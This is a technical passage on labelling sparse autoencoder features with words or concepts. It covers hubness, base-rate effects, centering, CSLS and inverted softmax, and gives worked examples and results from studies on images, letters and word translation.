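MCC = (j − πq) / √(π(1 − π) q(1 − q))

When the feature is unrelated to the concept, j equals πq on average and the MCC is about 0, however active the feature is. F1, however, is about 2πq/(π + q), which rises with q.

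Either effect can produce a high k-occurrence, and the remedies differ. Centering the concept vectors removes the bonus f · c̄ but doesn't change which inputs activate a feature. Replacing F1 with MCC removes the base-rate effect but doesn't affect a search by cosine. To separate the two effects in an F1 search, a researcher could shuffle each feature's activations among the inputs, which keeps q but destroys any relation to the concept. If a feature scores nearly as high after shuffling, its score comes from its base rate.

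Geometry can also cause a high base rate. An SAE's encoder activates a feature when w · a plus a constant is large enough, where w is now the feature's encoder vector. If m is the average activation, a feature with a high w · m starts closer to its threshold on every input, and it will be active on most inputs unless the constant compensates.

### Birds and everyday objects

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, searched for features on a large scale. They used two collections of photographs that people had labeled: CUB, with 312 attributes of birds such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO, with 80 kinds of objects. They trained four types of SAE on embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features, and counted a feature as present in a photograph if its activation was above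 zero.

The paper's simplest search matches each attribute to the single feature with the highest F1. The paper calls this one-to-one matching, although the same feature can be chosen for several attributes. Some sharing is inevitable in the smallest dictionary, which has 2.4 attributes per feature. The largest has an average of 0.08, so a feature chosen for ten attributes would have about 130 times the average. The paper notes that such sharing can occur but reports no counts.

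Their alternative matches each attribute with a group of up to three features. It starts with the feature that agrees best with the attribute, measured by a version of F1 that usually gives precision more weight than recall. It then removes the photographs this feature covers and looks for the feature that agrees best with the attribute on the rest. The search stops early if another feature would not raise the F1 of the group, which counts as active when any of its features is. These groups consistently scored higher than single features.

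The gain depends on choosing features that complement each other. For one SAE with 256 features, trained on COCO, groups of up to ten complementary features scored 0.34 above an untrained SAE, while the ten features with the highest individual F1 scored only 0.08 above it. Complementary groups suit a concept that an SAE has split into varieties, such as horses in fields and horses with riders. They can't represent a combination, because "stripes or belly" is not the same as "striped belly".

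Klotz and colleagues also trained a linear probe for each attribute on the original embeddings, as an upper bound. All SAEs scored well below the probes on CUB, so the embeddings contain information that the matched features miss. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for ten classes of photographs. A linear classifier reached an F1 of about 0.998 on the data it was trained on, while the best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 for one type of SAE and 0.752 for another. When no feature fits a concept, the search still returns the highest-scoring one, which can be a broad one. For purple underparts, a rare attribute, none of the four photographs that most activated the matched group showed a bird with purple underparts.

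Untrained SAEs, whose weights are random, scored clearly lower than trained ones but above zero. Their scores rose steadily with dictionary size for both collections and both models, because a larger dictionary gives more chances for an accidental match. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained score from the trained one. Always-active features can also inflate scores. An average CUB photograph has about 32 of the 312 attributes, so a single always-active feature could be selected as the best match for every attribute and average an F1 of up to .19.

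A second test, by Klotz and colleagues, checks whether matched features switch on or off as expected when one thing in an image changes. They used an image editor to change one attribute of a bird or remove one kind of object from a scene, which gave 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes. An always-active feature can't respond to the edit, so it scores zero. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero as well. For one type of SAE trained on CUB, larger dictionaries improved the F1 match up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Many of the better matches therefore didn't track the attribute itself.

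The edits also affected features that should have stayed the same. For attributes that an edit did not change, the matched group switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low. A feature matched to many attributes would contribute to such changes, but so would unintended side effects of the editing. It can also be correct for attributes to share a feature. For example, "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may all match a feature for yellow, which is too coarse for any of them but represents something they have in common.

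### Letters

Zhang and colleagues also searched for features that represent the first letter of a token. They used 168,964 tokens made up of English letters and 36 SAEs of the language model Gemma-2-2B, for a total of 936 SAE-letter pairs. A probe identified the first letter from the model's activations with 95.8% accuracy, so the activations contained this information. For each letter, they took the features that were active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter, and chose the one that was active on the fewest tokens overall.

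Only 5% of the pairs had a near-exact match, where the feature was active on at least 70% of the tokens that begin with the letter and at least 70% of the tokens that activated it began with that letter. The most common result, at 55% of the pairs, was a feature that was active on almost all of the letter's tokens (a median of 97%) but on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has, so only about a third of the tokens that activate it can begin with the right letter. Choosing the feature with the highest F1 instead gave the same feature for 63% of the pairs and left the share of near-exact matches at 5%.

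These features are too broad, and their extra activations follow a pattern. The feature for b is also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Depending on the letter, the chosen feature was active on 25% to 90% of tokens that had the letter in second but not first place, and on 3% to 27% of tokens that had it in neither. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the SAEs learned something like "the letter near the start". Neither centering nor a different measure of agreement would supply the missing feature for "starts with b".

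Two different letters had the same chosen feature in only 0.3% of cases, or about one pair of letters per SAE if every letter had a feature. This doesn't rule out a large hub, because the search rules had already removed the most likely candidates. The search chose the smallest suitable feature, which works against broad ones. For about 30% of the letter-SAE pairs, either no feature covered the letter or the smallest one that did was active on more than half of all tokens. Zhang and colleagues treated these letters as having no feature.

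Sharing was much more common when one concept contained another, as s contains st. In 39% of 58,104 such pairs, the narrower concept had no feature of its own and shared the broader one's. In one SAE, the same feature was chosen for w, wa and tw. It responds to w near the start of a token, and the selection rule favored it over the feature for t because it is smaller. The published percentages describe pairs of concepts, so they don't show the largest number of concepts matched to a single feature.

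For each letter, Zhang and colleagues also found the feature whose encoder vector was most closely aligned with the probe direction. In some SAEs, this search gave much broader features. The table shows the averages over all letters for three SAEs with about 65,000 features each, which differ in how many features are active on each token.

| Active features per token | Letters with at least half of their tokens activating the feature | Precision | F1 |
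|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.3 | .80 | .39 |
| 160 | 1.0 | .42 | .55 |
| 640 | 8.9 | .16 | .19 |

With 640 active features per token, the feature aligned with a letter was active on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters. Each letter could still be matched to its own feature, because this count only measures activity. But the result shows that a feature can align well with the probe direction and still be unselective, and that whether it looks specific depends heavily on the SAE's sparsity.

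### Matching features across training runs

Researchers use the same kind of search to test whether a feature reappears when they retrain an SAE from different random starting weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same activations of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they found the decoder vector in another SAE that had the highest cosine with the feature's own, and counted a match if the cosine was at least 0.7. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This rule allows several features to match the same counterpart, so a hub could make many features look reproducible when they are not.

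A threshold of 0.7 limits this risk, because the features that share a counterpart must also resemble one another. If n features of length 1 all have a cosine of at least t with the same vector, their sum has a length of at least nt, and it follows that the average cosine between them is at least

(nt² − 1) / (n − 1)

If a vector has cosine t with each of 100 features, the average cosine between pairs of those features must be at least .48 for t = 0.7, but only .08 for t = 0.3, a typical cosine between a photograph and its caption. A word can therefore have a cosine of 0.3 with 100 features that are almost perpendicular to one another, but a counterpart can't have a cosine of 0.7 with all of them.

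Measurements are consistent with this. When Gerasimov and colleagues allowed each counterpart to match only one feature, the set of matched features overlapped 97.8% with the set found without that limit. Every match under the stricter rule also counts under the looser one, so only about 2% of the matched features had depended on sharing a counterpart. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also found little difference between the two rules. Under their stricter definition of a match, which also compares encoder vectors, 42% of features were shared for an SAE of the small model Pythia-160M and 30% for a larger SAE of Llama 3 8B. The feature that best matches a concept in one SAE may therefore have no counterpart in another.

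The match rate also depends on training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.9 and also lets features share a counterpart. In one configuration, 31% of features matched after training on about 101 million activations. Fewer than 1% matched when the SAEs were trained repeatedly on a sample of 12,288 activations.

Some comparisons use activations instead of decoder vectors, which can bring back the base-rate effect. Suvorikova and colleagues, who compare whole dictionaries by optimal transport, use a measure that doesn't subtract each feature's average activation. If two features are each active on half of the inputs, independently and always with the same strength, their similarity is .5. *Semantic Convergence* (2025), which matches features between language models of different sizes, uses the Pearson correlation, which subtracts the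 averages and would give 0 in this example. Its matching method also has a many-to-one version, in which a feature can be the counterpart of many others.

### Neighbor crowding

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single run which features would reappear in other runs. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the small language model Pythia-70M. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both of two other runs, using a cosine threshold of 0.7, and unstable if it had a match in neither. Neighbor crowding is the average cosine between a feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbors in the same SAE.

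Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues expected. Given a random stable feature and a random unstable one, ranking by crowding placed the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with 61% for ranking by how often each feature was active. Combining six statistics raised this to 87%.

False matches could have produced this result, since a feature in a crowded region is more likely to have a match that meets the 0.7 threshold by chance. To test this, Lim and colleagues randomly rotated the other dictionary, which preserves its crowding but destroys any correspondence between the two dictionaries. No pair then reached 0.7, and crowding predicted the closest matches no better than chance. The rotation also removes any mean direction the dictionaries share, so this control alone can't rule out hubs near that direction.

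Comparing activations gives more convincing evidence. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. The correlation was even higher, at 0.95, in the most crowded tenth of the features. Most of the matches therefore seem to be real, although the median could be this high even with a small group of false ones.

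Crowding measures local density, or how close a feature's own neighbors are. It does not measure hubness, which depends on k-occurrence, the number of other features that have the feature among their k nearest neighbors. Suppose eleven features form a tight cluster in which every pair has a cosine of .9, and all other features are far away. Each feature in the cluster has a crowding of .9, but its k-occurrence for k = 10 is exactly 10, the average. A twelfth feature with a cosine of .6 to all eleven would have a crowding of .6, which is still high, but it would not be among the ten nearest neighbors of any of them, so it could be an antihub.

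Crowding and hubness could still be related in real dictionaries. If density gradients cause hubs, crowded features should often be hubs. Lim and colleagues did not report k-occurrence, but it could be calculated within each SAE from the cosines they computed for crowding. Their comparisons between runs would also show how many features in one run share each counterpart in another.

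## Centering the vectors before matching

Centering a set of vectors means subtracting their average from each one. If a program centers the features before comparing them with words, no word's score includes a bonus m · c for resembling the average feature. This correction requires no training and adds only one inner product per word. Its effect depends on which average the program subtracts and whether it rescales the vectors afterward.

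### The gap between images and text

An image model's features come from images and the word vectors from a text encoder, so matching them means comparing vectors across the modality gap, the separation between the regions that images and texts occupy. The usual measure of the gap is the difference between the average image vector and the average text vector,

g = μ_I − μ_T

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of g for six models whose vectors all have length 1. On captioned web images, the length ranged from 0.51 to 1.08. It was 0.72 for OpenAI's smallest CLIP model, and a linear classifier could separate that model's image and text vectors without error. Earlier studies attribute the gap to the narrow cone that each encoder's vectors occupy and to CLIP's training, which only requires an image to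 be closer to its own caption than to other captions.

A gap can create hubs only because words differ in their inner product with g. If all words had the same inner product with g, moving the images along g would change every word's score by the same amount.

### What each subtraction changes

Let m be the mean of the features and c̄ the mean of the concept vectors. Subtracting m from a feature f gives

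(f − m) · c = f · c − m · c

Subtracting the mean feature vector from every feature lowers each concept's score by that concept's average over all features, so the order of the concepts can change. Subtracting the mean concept vector, c̄, from every concept lowers all of a feature's scores by the same amount, f · c̄, so the order stays the same. Subtracting the SAE's bias from the words preserves the order for the same reason. In a search for the feature that best matches a given concept, only subtracting c̄ can change the order of the features.

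Centering the words does matter if the program then rescales them to length 1, because rescaling divides each word's score by |c − c̄|, the length of its centered vector. Suppose two words have centered scores of .06 and .09, and centered vectors of length .3 and .9. After rescaling, the scores are .20 and .10, so their order flips. Rescaling magnifies the scores of words close to the average word. In the SemanticLens software, it does the same for labels close to the empty prompt. Rescaling the features doesn't change the order of the words for any feature, because it divides all of a feature's scores by the same number.

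For nearest-word naming, the simplest choice is therefore to center the features and leave the words at length 1. The table shows the result for the earlier example, where the average scores of the four words are .148 for "zebra", .146 for "sunglasses", .142 for "fog" and .332 for "graphics".

| Feature | zebra | sunglasses | fog | graphics | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | .152 | −.046 | −.022 | −.022 | zebra |
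| f2 | −.038 | .144 | −.042 | −.012 | sunglasses |
| f3 | −.028 | −.036 | .138 | −.032 | fog |
| f4 | −.048 | −.026 | −.032 | .028 | graphics |
| f5 | −.038 | −.036 | −.042 | .038 | graphics |

All five labels are now correct. The calculation treats the original cosines as inner products, which is exact if all the vectors have length 1. Dividing each row of centered scores by the length of f − m would turn the scores into cosines without changing the labels.

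Centering also has a cost. For f4, the lead of "graphics" over the next word shrinks from .24 to .054, because f4 and f5 themselves raise the average for "graphics". If a word scores a on the features that represent it and b on all others, and a share s of the features represent it, its centered score on the right features is

(1 − s)(a − b)

When 7% of the features represent dogs, "dog" keeps 93% of its advantage after centering, but when nearly all features represent one concept, the correct word keeps almost none. If the example contained only f4 and f5, f4 would no longer match "graphics" after centering, and f5 would have a tie between "graphics" and "zebra". If it contained a single feature, every centered score would be zero. The mean should therefore come from a large and varied set of features.

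The average being subtracted should also come from the vectors that the program matches. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* describes image embeddings as sums of word embeddings with no negative weights, which doesn't work well if images and words lie in separate cones. The method therefore subtracts the average MSCOCO image embedding from each image embedding and the average word embedding from each word embedding, then rescales the results to length 1. The average image is a reasonable choice because the queries are images. If the queries are decoder vectors instead, subtracting the average image could penalize words for resembling a component that is in the SAE's bias but not in the decoder vectors.

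### Evidence within a single set of texts

The best evidence that centering reduces hubs comes from searches in which queries and candidates belong to the same set. Suzuki and colleagues extended their proof about average scores to centered data. Before centering, a candidate h outscores a candidate l by (h − l) · μ on average, where μ is the true mean. If x̄ is the mean of the sample, centering changes this to

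(h − l) · (μ − x̄)

which is close to zero when the sample mean is close to the true mean. Centering shifts the distribution of the differences without changing its shape. A candidate whose scores vary unusually widely can therefore still reach the top of many rankings, as a token with a long vector does in a language model.

In Suzuki and colleagues' artificial data with ten clusters, centering raised the share of a vector's ten nearest neighbors that came from its own cluster from 22.7% to 31.6%. They then tested real texts, represented as weighted word counts. For 57 ambiguous English words, they inferred the meaning of each occurrence from the most similar sentences. Centering reduced the average k-skewness from 4.55 to 1.19 and raised the F1 score from 60.3 to 64.0. Giving vectors with high total similarity more weight in the mean, which moves the origin further toward the hubs, raised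 the F1 score to 64.8, but this variant was not consistently better on other data.

Centering was much less effective in the larger collections that Hara and colleagues studied in their paper on localized centering. The table combines document-classification results from both papers, with k-skewness measured at k = 10. The first two rows are from Suzuki and colleagues.

| Collection | Documents | k-skewness, cosine | k-skewness, centered | Correct, cosine | Correct, centered |
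|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Transcribed | 201 | 1.61 | 0.11 | 56.7% | 61.2% |
| Mini Newsgroups | 2,000 | 4.37 | 1.56 | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| WebKB | 4,168 | 2.64 | 2.85 | 75.3% | 75.6% |
| Reuters-52 | 9,100 | 14.82 | 11.04 | 87.2% | 88.5% |
| TDT2-30 | 9,394 | 3.63 | 3.18 | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| 20Newsgroups | 18,820 | 3.25 | 2.99 | 85.9% | 86.0% |

Hara and colleagues explain the difference with artificial data. With 2,000 points in 4,000 dimensions, centering reduced k-skewness from 4.45 to 0.27. With 10,000 points in 500 dimensions, k-skewness only fell from 5.88 to 5.82. In the second dataset, a point's k-occurrence correlated only 0.18 with its similarity to the overall mean, but 0.77 with its similarity to the mean of its own 20 nearest neighbors. The hubs in that dataset were local, so subtracting a global mean can't remove them.

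Localized centering reduces hubs by subtracting each candidate's average similarity to its own nearest neighbors. It lowered k-skewness to between 0.81 and 1.76 in the four larger collections. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.9 percentage points in three of them and stayed the same in TDT2-30, so reducing hubs doesn't always improve accuracy.

Local hubs are plausible among feature labels. Suppose a word scores .30 on the 5% of features that represent animals and .10 on the rest, although it is the right label for only a few of the animal features. Its average is .11, so centering lowers its scores by only .01 more than those of a word that scores .10 everywhere. Its unfair advantage over that word on the animal features falls only from .20 to .19.

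### Moving the two means together

Some researchers try to close the modality gap by moving images and texts toward each other, which looks similar to centering but can create hubs. Sato and colleagues did this in the classification experiment mentioned earlier, which used OpenAI's smallest CLIP model and ten data sets. They replaced each image vector x with x − αg and each class vector t with t + αg, varied the strength α from −0.5 to 0.5, and rescaled the vectors. Before rescaling, the score is

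(x − αg) · (t + αg) = x · t + α x · g − α g · t − α²|g|²

For a given image, the only new term that differs between classes is −α g · t, the strength α times the bonus b = −g · t.

As α increased, the gap shrank steadily. Average accuracy rose at first and then fell. At α = 0.5, where the two means meet, it was 15.1 percentage points lower than the uncorrected model's.

Sato and colleagues checked whether the bonus predicts which classes absorb the predictions at that strength. They computed Spearman (rank) correlations between b and three counts for each class, and averaged them over the data sets:

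- 0.743 with the number of images assigned to the class
- 0.804 with the increase in that number since before the correction
- 0.778 with the number of images that had been classified correctly and were now wrongly assigned to the class

All three correlations were positive in every data set. Across the data sets, each at its least accurate setting, 33,804 correct predictions became wrong and 5,238 wrong ones became correct. On average, 67.2% of the predictions that became wrong in a data set changed to one of the five most common new answers.

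The Gini coefficient of the class counts shows the same concentration. Over the range of strengths, its rank correlation with accuracy averaged −0.922 and was negative in all ten data sets. A correlation can't establish that the bonus causes the hubs, so Sato and colleagues subtracted αb from each class's score at α = 0.5. The Gini coefficient fell in every data set, and accuracy partly recovered in most of them. The bonus therefore probably helps create the hubs, though other effects of the shift may contribute.

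The problem persisted with larger models and richer descriptions. CLIP's ViT-L/14 model lost 10.5 points on average at α = 0.5. Sato and colleagues replaced the class names with descriptions of each class's characteristics on one data set, and the Gini coefficient still roughly doubled. CLIPRefine, which narrows the gap through further training, didn't concentrate predictions this way, so a smaller gap isn't harmful in itself.

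Why does moving the means together do damage if centering removes a bonus? The algebra suggests an answer. After the shift, and before rescaling, a class's average score over the images contains

(1 − α) μ_I · t + α μ_T · t

At α = 0.5, half of this bonus depends on similarity to the average text, so words close to the average text now have an advantage. The shift has replaced one shared mean with another. Centering the images moves their mean to zero, which removes the bonus.

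Dhimoïla and colleagues compared these options on image and text vectors rebuilt by an SAE. They measured how often the correct image or caption ranked first among 256 candidates, and the accuracy on ImageNet classes. The table gives the average change over six models, in percentage points.

| Change to the vectors | First hits, web images | First hits, COCO | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
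| Move both means to zero | +1.0 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| Move both means to their midpoint | −8.4 | −11.1 | −2.5 |
| Move both means to one random point | −6.2 | −9.9 | −1.6 |

The random point has no relation to images or text, so giving both sets the same nonzero mean was enough to do harm, whatever its direction. The gains from moving both means to zero are small, however. When Sato and colleagues centered and rescaled the original CLIP vectors, accuracy fell by 4.2 points on photographs of flowers and rose by 4.1 points on satellite images. The flower photographs are unevenly divided among the classes, so centering may have penalized the common flowers. Rescaling the class vectors could also have contributed.

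Sato and colleagues limit their conclusions to image classification, but the formula for the bonus holds for any fixed list of candidates. Choosing the nearest of 20,000 words for a feature also resembles classification more than retrieval, because the program keeps only one answer. A researcher who moves decoder and word vectors toward each other should therefore expect some words to gain an advantage unrelated to the feature.

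The effect can't be assumed to be the same size for decoder vectors as for images, since their means may differ. The concentration of labels is also harder to interpret for a dictionary of features, because nobody knows the true distribution. In an image collection, researchers can compare the Gini coefficient of the predictions with that of the true classes, which is .402 for the most uneven of the ten data sets.

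### Which directions to remove

Subtracting a mean is different from removing its direction. If u is the direction of m, scaled to length 1, and f = m + r as before, removing u from every feature and word takes away

(f · u)(c · u) = m · c + (r · u)(c · u)

The first term is the bonus that centering also removes. The second depends on both the feature and the word, so it can be evidence that they match.

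In *TowerBridge*, Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) provide evidence that CLIP needs such directions. They looked for directions along which images match similar but wrong captions better than their own. The two strongest were close to the shared mean of images and texts and to the modality gap. Removing them worsened retrieval in every CLIP model tested, but shrinking them by 10% improved it in every one. A method that slightly shrinks a quarter of all directions improved retrieval on COCO in all 21 models. In the median model, the share of failed image searches that ended at a hub fell from 28% to 19%.

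Alomari and colleagues also report that centering lowers CLIP retrieval, whereas Dhimoïla and colleagues found small gains. The two groups used different vectors and candidate sets, so each could be right about its own setting. Their disagreement is a reason to check feature labels made with centered vectors against a sample that people have judged. The recipe is hard to apply to features because it needs thousands of correct image-caption pairs, and there is no comparable list of correctly named features.

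Dhimoïla and colleagues locate the gap in particular SAE features. They trained SAEs on images and texts together, with a small penalty that encourages matching images and captions to activate the same features. Most features were active for both images and texts, but a few very strong ones were active only for images or only for texts. Within each of these two groups, the features pointed in almost the same direction and no two were ever active together, so each group worked like a single constant that the SAE had spread over several features.

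Switching off all features specific to either images or texts reduced the distance between the mean image and text vectors from 0.72 to 0.04 in OpenAI's smallest CLIP model. Its rate of correct first matches on web images fell from 88.2% to 76.0%, although most larger models lost little accuracy. The gap therefore consists mostly of information that matching doesn't need. Centering also brought the means together, but a test based on distances to neighboring vectors could still distinguish images from texts. This difference doesn't necessarily harm labels, because nearest-word naming only compares words with one another.

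These results suggest treating image-only features separately when choosing labels. Some of them respond to badly cropped pictures or book covers, and their vectors point toward the image region, where no word is close. Centering would still give each of them a nearest word. A program could instead measure how strongly each feature responds to images and to texts, leave the image-only features out of the mean, and name them from the images that activate them. Nobody has tested whether this produces better labels, but it would keep image-only features from affecting the scores of features that also respond to text.

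## Rescaling scores with CSLS and inverted softmax

Centering penalizes a word for its average score over all features. Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) averages over only the word's nearest features, so it can also penalize a word that is a hub in one region of the space. Inverted softmax divides a word's match to one feature by its total match to all features. Researchers developed both methods for word translation, such as finding the Italian word nearest to an English one.

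### How CSLS works

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, introduced CSLS for matching the words of two languages. With features and concepts in place of the two languages, the score is

CSLS(f, c) = 2 cos(f, c) − r(f) − r(c)

where r(f) is the feature's average cosine with its k nearest concepts and r(c) is the concept's average cosine with its k nearest features.

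When a feature is being named, its penalty r(f) is the same for every concept, so CSLS ranks concepts exactly as cos(f, c) − r(c)/2 does. The feature's penalty matters in the opposite search, for the feature that best matches a concept, and when a program compares the scores of different features, for example to discard the weakest labels. *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval* (Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies a penalty only to the candidate. *Unified Multi-Dataset Training for TBPS* (2026), which searches for photographs of a person from a written description, applies the same correction by subtracting a bias estimated from each photograph's nearest queries.

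In the example with five features and four words, let k = 2. The two highest scores for "zebra" are .30 and .12, so its penalty is .21. The penalties for "sunglasses" and "fog" are .205 and .20. The penalty for "graphics" is .365 because its two highest scores are .37 and .36. The table shows the resulting CSLS scores.

| Feature | r(f) | zebra | sunglasses | fog | graphics | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
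| f1 | .305 | .085 | −.310 | −.265 | −.050 | zebra |
| f2 | .305 | −.295 | .070 | −.305 | −.030 | sunglasses |
| f3 | .290 | −.260 | −.275 | .070 | −.055 | fog |
| f4 | .240 | −.250 | −.205 | −.220 | .115 | graphics |
| f5 | .240 | −.230 | −.225 | −.240 | .135 | graphics |

All five labels are correct for every k from 1 to 5. On f1, "graphics" has a cosine .01 higher than "zebra", but half the difference between their penalties is .0775, so "zebra" scores higher.

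CSLS also reduces the lead of the local hub that scores .30 on all animal features. On those features, centering cut the hub's lead over a word that scores .10 everywhere only from .20 to .19. If k is no larger than the number of animal features, the hub's penalty is .30 and the other word's is .10. CSLS subtracts half the difference, so the lead falls to .10. If k equals the total number of features, r(c) becomes the average score m · c, and CSLS removes half of the bonus that centering removes completely.

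### Overcorrecting a common concept

A high r(c) shows that a word scores well on several features, but it doesn't show whether the word is right for them. Suppose four features really represent dogs and "dog" scores .34 on each. "Hound" scores .30 on one of them and .15 on every other feature. With k = 2, the penalty is .34 for "dog" and .225 for "hound". Leaving out the feature's own penalty, the scores on that one feature are

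dog: 2 × .34 − .34 = .34

hound: 2 × .30 − .225 = .375

so CSLS changes a correct label from "dog" to "hound". The other three features keep "dog".

The result depends on how k compares with the number of features that share the concept. Suppose "dog" also scores .15 on every feature that doesn't represent dogs. With k = 1, the penalty for "hound" is .30 and "dog" stays ahead. Any k from 2 to 7 produces the wrong label. From k = 8 on, the average includes enough unrelated features for "dog" to win again. SemanticLens named 146 neurons "dog" in one layer. With that many dog features, "dog" would not win again until k reached 345. A k that large would weaken the correction for a word that is a hub for only fifty features.

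"Hound" is close, but a worse word, such as "leash", could also replace "dog". With ten or more dog features and k = 10, any word that scores more than .25 on one of them and .15 elsewhere would do so. In a large dictionary, centering would keep "dog" as the label, because four features, or even 146 out of many thousands, hardly change the word's overall average.

Choosing k is probably harder for labels than published tests suggest. Conneau and colleagues got nearly the same translation accuracy with 5, 10 and 50 neighbors. In *MINER*, Alquwayfili, AlMeshal and colleagues (2026) used CSLS to search for photographs and found little difference between 5, 10 and 20 neighbors, though using only one gave about one percentage point fewer correct first results. But a word is the right translation of only a few words in another language, so most of its ten nearest neighbors are wrong matches and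 their average mainly measures undeserved similarity. A label could correctly describe all ten of its nearest features in an SAE dictionary, so the average may instead measure similarity the label deserves.

*SATTC* (2026), which matches recordings of brain activity to images, criticizes a fixed k because it can penalize rare classes in sparse regions too much, and because a small k doesn't always suppress hubs in dense regions. Its method instead varies the number of neighbors by query and class.

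### Inverted softmax

An ordinary softmax converts a feature's scores into probabilities by dividing each by a total over all concepts. That total is the same for every concept, so it can't change their order. Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, divide by a total over the queries instead. For labels, this gives

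IS(f, c) = exp(β cos(f, c)) / Σ exp(β cos(f′, c))

where the sum runs over all features f′ and β, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly high scores dominate. Smith and colleagues also include a factor that depends only on the query, which leaves the ranking unchanged. They interpret the score as the probability that the candidate would translate back into the query. For a label, it measures how much of a word's total match belongs to this particular feature.

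With β = 20, "zebra" has .92 of its total on f1, while "graphics" has .11 there and the rest spread over the other four features. For f4, "graphics" has a share of .30, and no other word has more than .03. All five labels are again correct.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, rewrite inverted softmax as a fixed adjustment for each candidate. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives

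cos(f, c) − (1/β) log Σ exp(β cos(f′, c))

The second term is a penalty that depends on the concept but not on the feature being named. When β is close to zero, the penalty approaches the concept's average score plus a constant that is the same for all concepts, so the ranking becomes the same as with centering. When β is very large, the penalty approaches the concept's highest score on any feature. Every concept then scores about zero on its best feature, however poor the match, so an obscure concept can tie with the correct one.

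The result in the dog example depends heavily on β. At β = 20, inverted softmax keeps "dog" if the dictionary contains at least 104 other features on which both words score .15. At β = 50, the dictionary needs about 6,300 such features. A higher β gives the three other dog features more weight in the total, and they count against "dog" even though the word is right for them.

Smith and colleagues chose the β that gave known translation pairs from a training dictionary the highest probability under an ordinary softmax. Researchers who label features rarely have a comparable list of correct names. They also can't safely copy a value from another model, because the right β depends on the scale of the cosines. If all cosines were halved, β would have to double to give the same ranking. CSLS doesn't have this problem, since halving all cosines halves every score and leaves the order unchanged.

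Alquwayfili and colleagues had the same problem with a related method. Its default of β = 20 failed badly on their models, and they attribute the failure to the range of the similarities. In SigLIP 2, a newer relative of CLIP, the average cosine between photographs and their matching captions was only .139. Cosines between decoder vectors and words could have yet another scale.

Pan and colleagues also proved that inverted softmax maximizes the total similarity of the matches, plus a term that favors spreading them out, on the condition that every candidate receives the same total weight. This condition suits a retrieval benchmark in which every photograph has the same number of captions, but it suits a concept vocabulary much less well, because "car" may be the right label for dozens of features while thousands of words fit none. The condition pushes the labels toward equal use, although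 words can still receive different numbers of features because it applies to the weights and not to the final labels.

### WPMI has the same form

CLIP-Dissect, which names neurons from the images that activate them, already contains a correction of this kind. With λ = 1, its WPMI score for a neuron with top images B can be rewritten as

WPMI(t) = log( p(t|B) / Σ p(t|Bⱼ) ) + log |C|

where the sum runs over the |C| neurons in the layer. The last term is the same for every concept. The rest is the logarithm of an inverted softmax, with neurons as the queries and p(t|B) in place of exp(β cos(f, c)).

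Here β corresponds to the softmax constant times the number of top images, which is 2 × 28 = 56 with the published settings. The remaining difference from a plain inverted softmax is that each neuron's term in the sum includes its own factor exp(−zⱼ), from the softmax over the concepts. Neurons whose images fit many concepts well therefore count less toward the penalty.

The identity holds only for λ = 1, the value that Oikarinen and Weng chose for SoftWPMI. For WPMI they chose λ = 0.6, which weakens the penalty much as CSLS does by subtracting only half of r(c). *CoSy* (2024), which presents a method for evaluating neuron descriptions, describes SoftWPMI as a generalization of WPMI. SoftWPMI calculates the fit between a concept and a neuron differently but still divides by the concept's total fit.

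### Evidence from word translation

In word translation, the correct answers are known and researchers can change the score without changing the vectors. Conneau and colleagues used 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Wikipedia. They learned a rotation from 5,000 known word pairs to align the two languages, then searched 200,000 candidates for translations of 1,500 test words. The table shows how often the top-ranked candidate was correct.

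| Translation | Nearest neighbor | Inverted softmax | CSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 77.4% | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| English to German | 68.4% | 71.1% | 73.5% |
| English to Russian | 47.0% | 49.5% | 51.7% |
| English to Chinese | 40.6% | 35.7% | 42.7% |
| Chinese to English | 30.2% | 37.5% | 36.7% |
| Esperanto to English | 20.4% | 27.9% | 25.3% |

CSLS beat the plain nearest neighbor in all twelve translation directions tested, and inverted softmax did so in eleven. CSLS was ahead of inverted softmax in eight directions, behind in three and tied in one. From English to Chinese, inverted softmax scored almost five points lower than the plain nearest neighbor, so it can make results worse even on a task it was designed for.

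Smith and colleagues had earlier found gains of similar size with different vectors. Inverted softmax raised English-to-Italian accuracy from 36.9% to 41.7% and Italian-to-English accuracy from 32.2% to 37.3%. To save computation, they calculated each candidate's total from 1,500 randomly chosen source words instead of all 200,000 in the vocabulary. A sample can therefore be enough to estimate the penalties.

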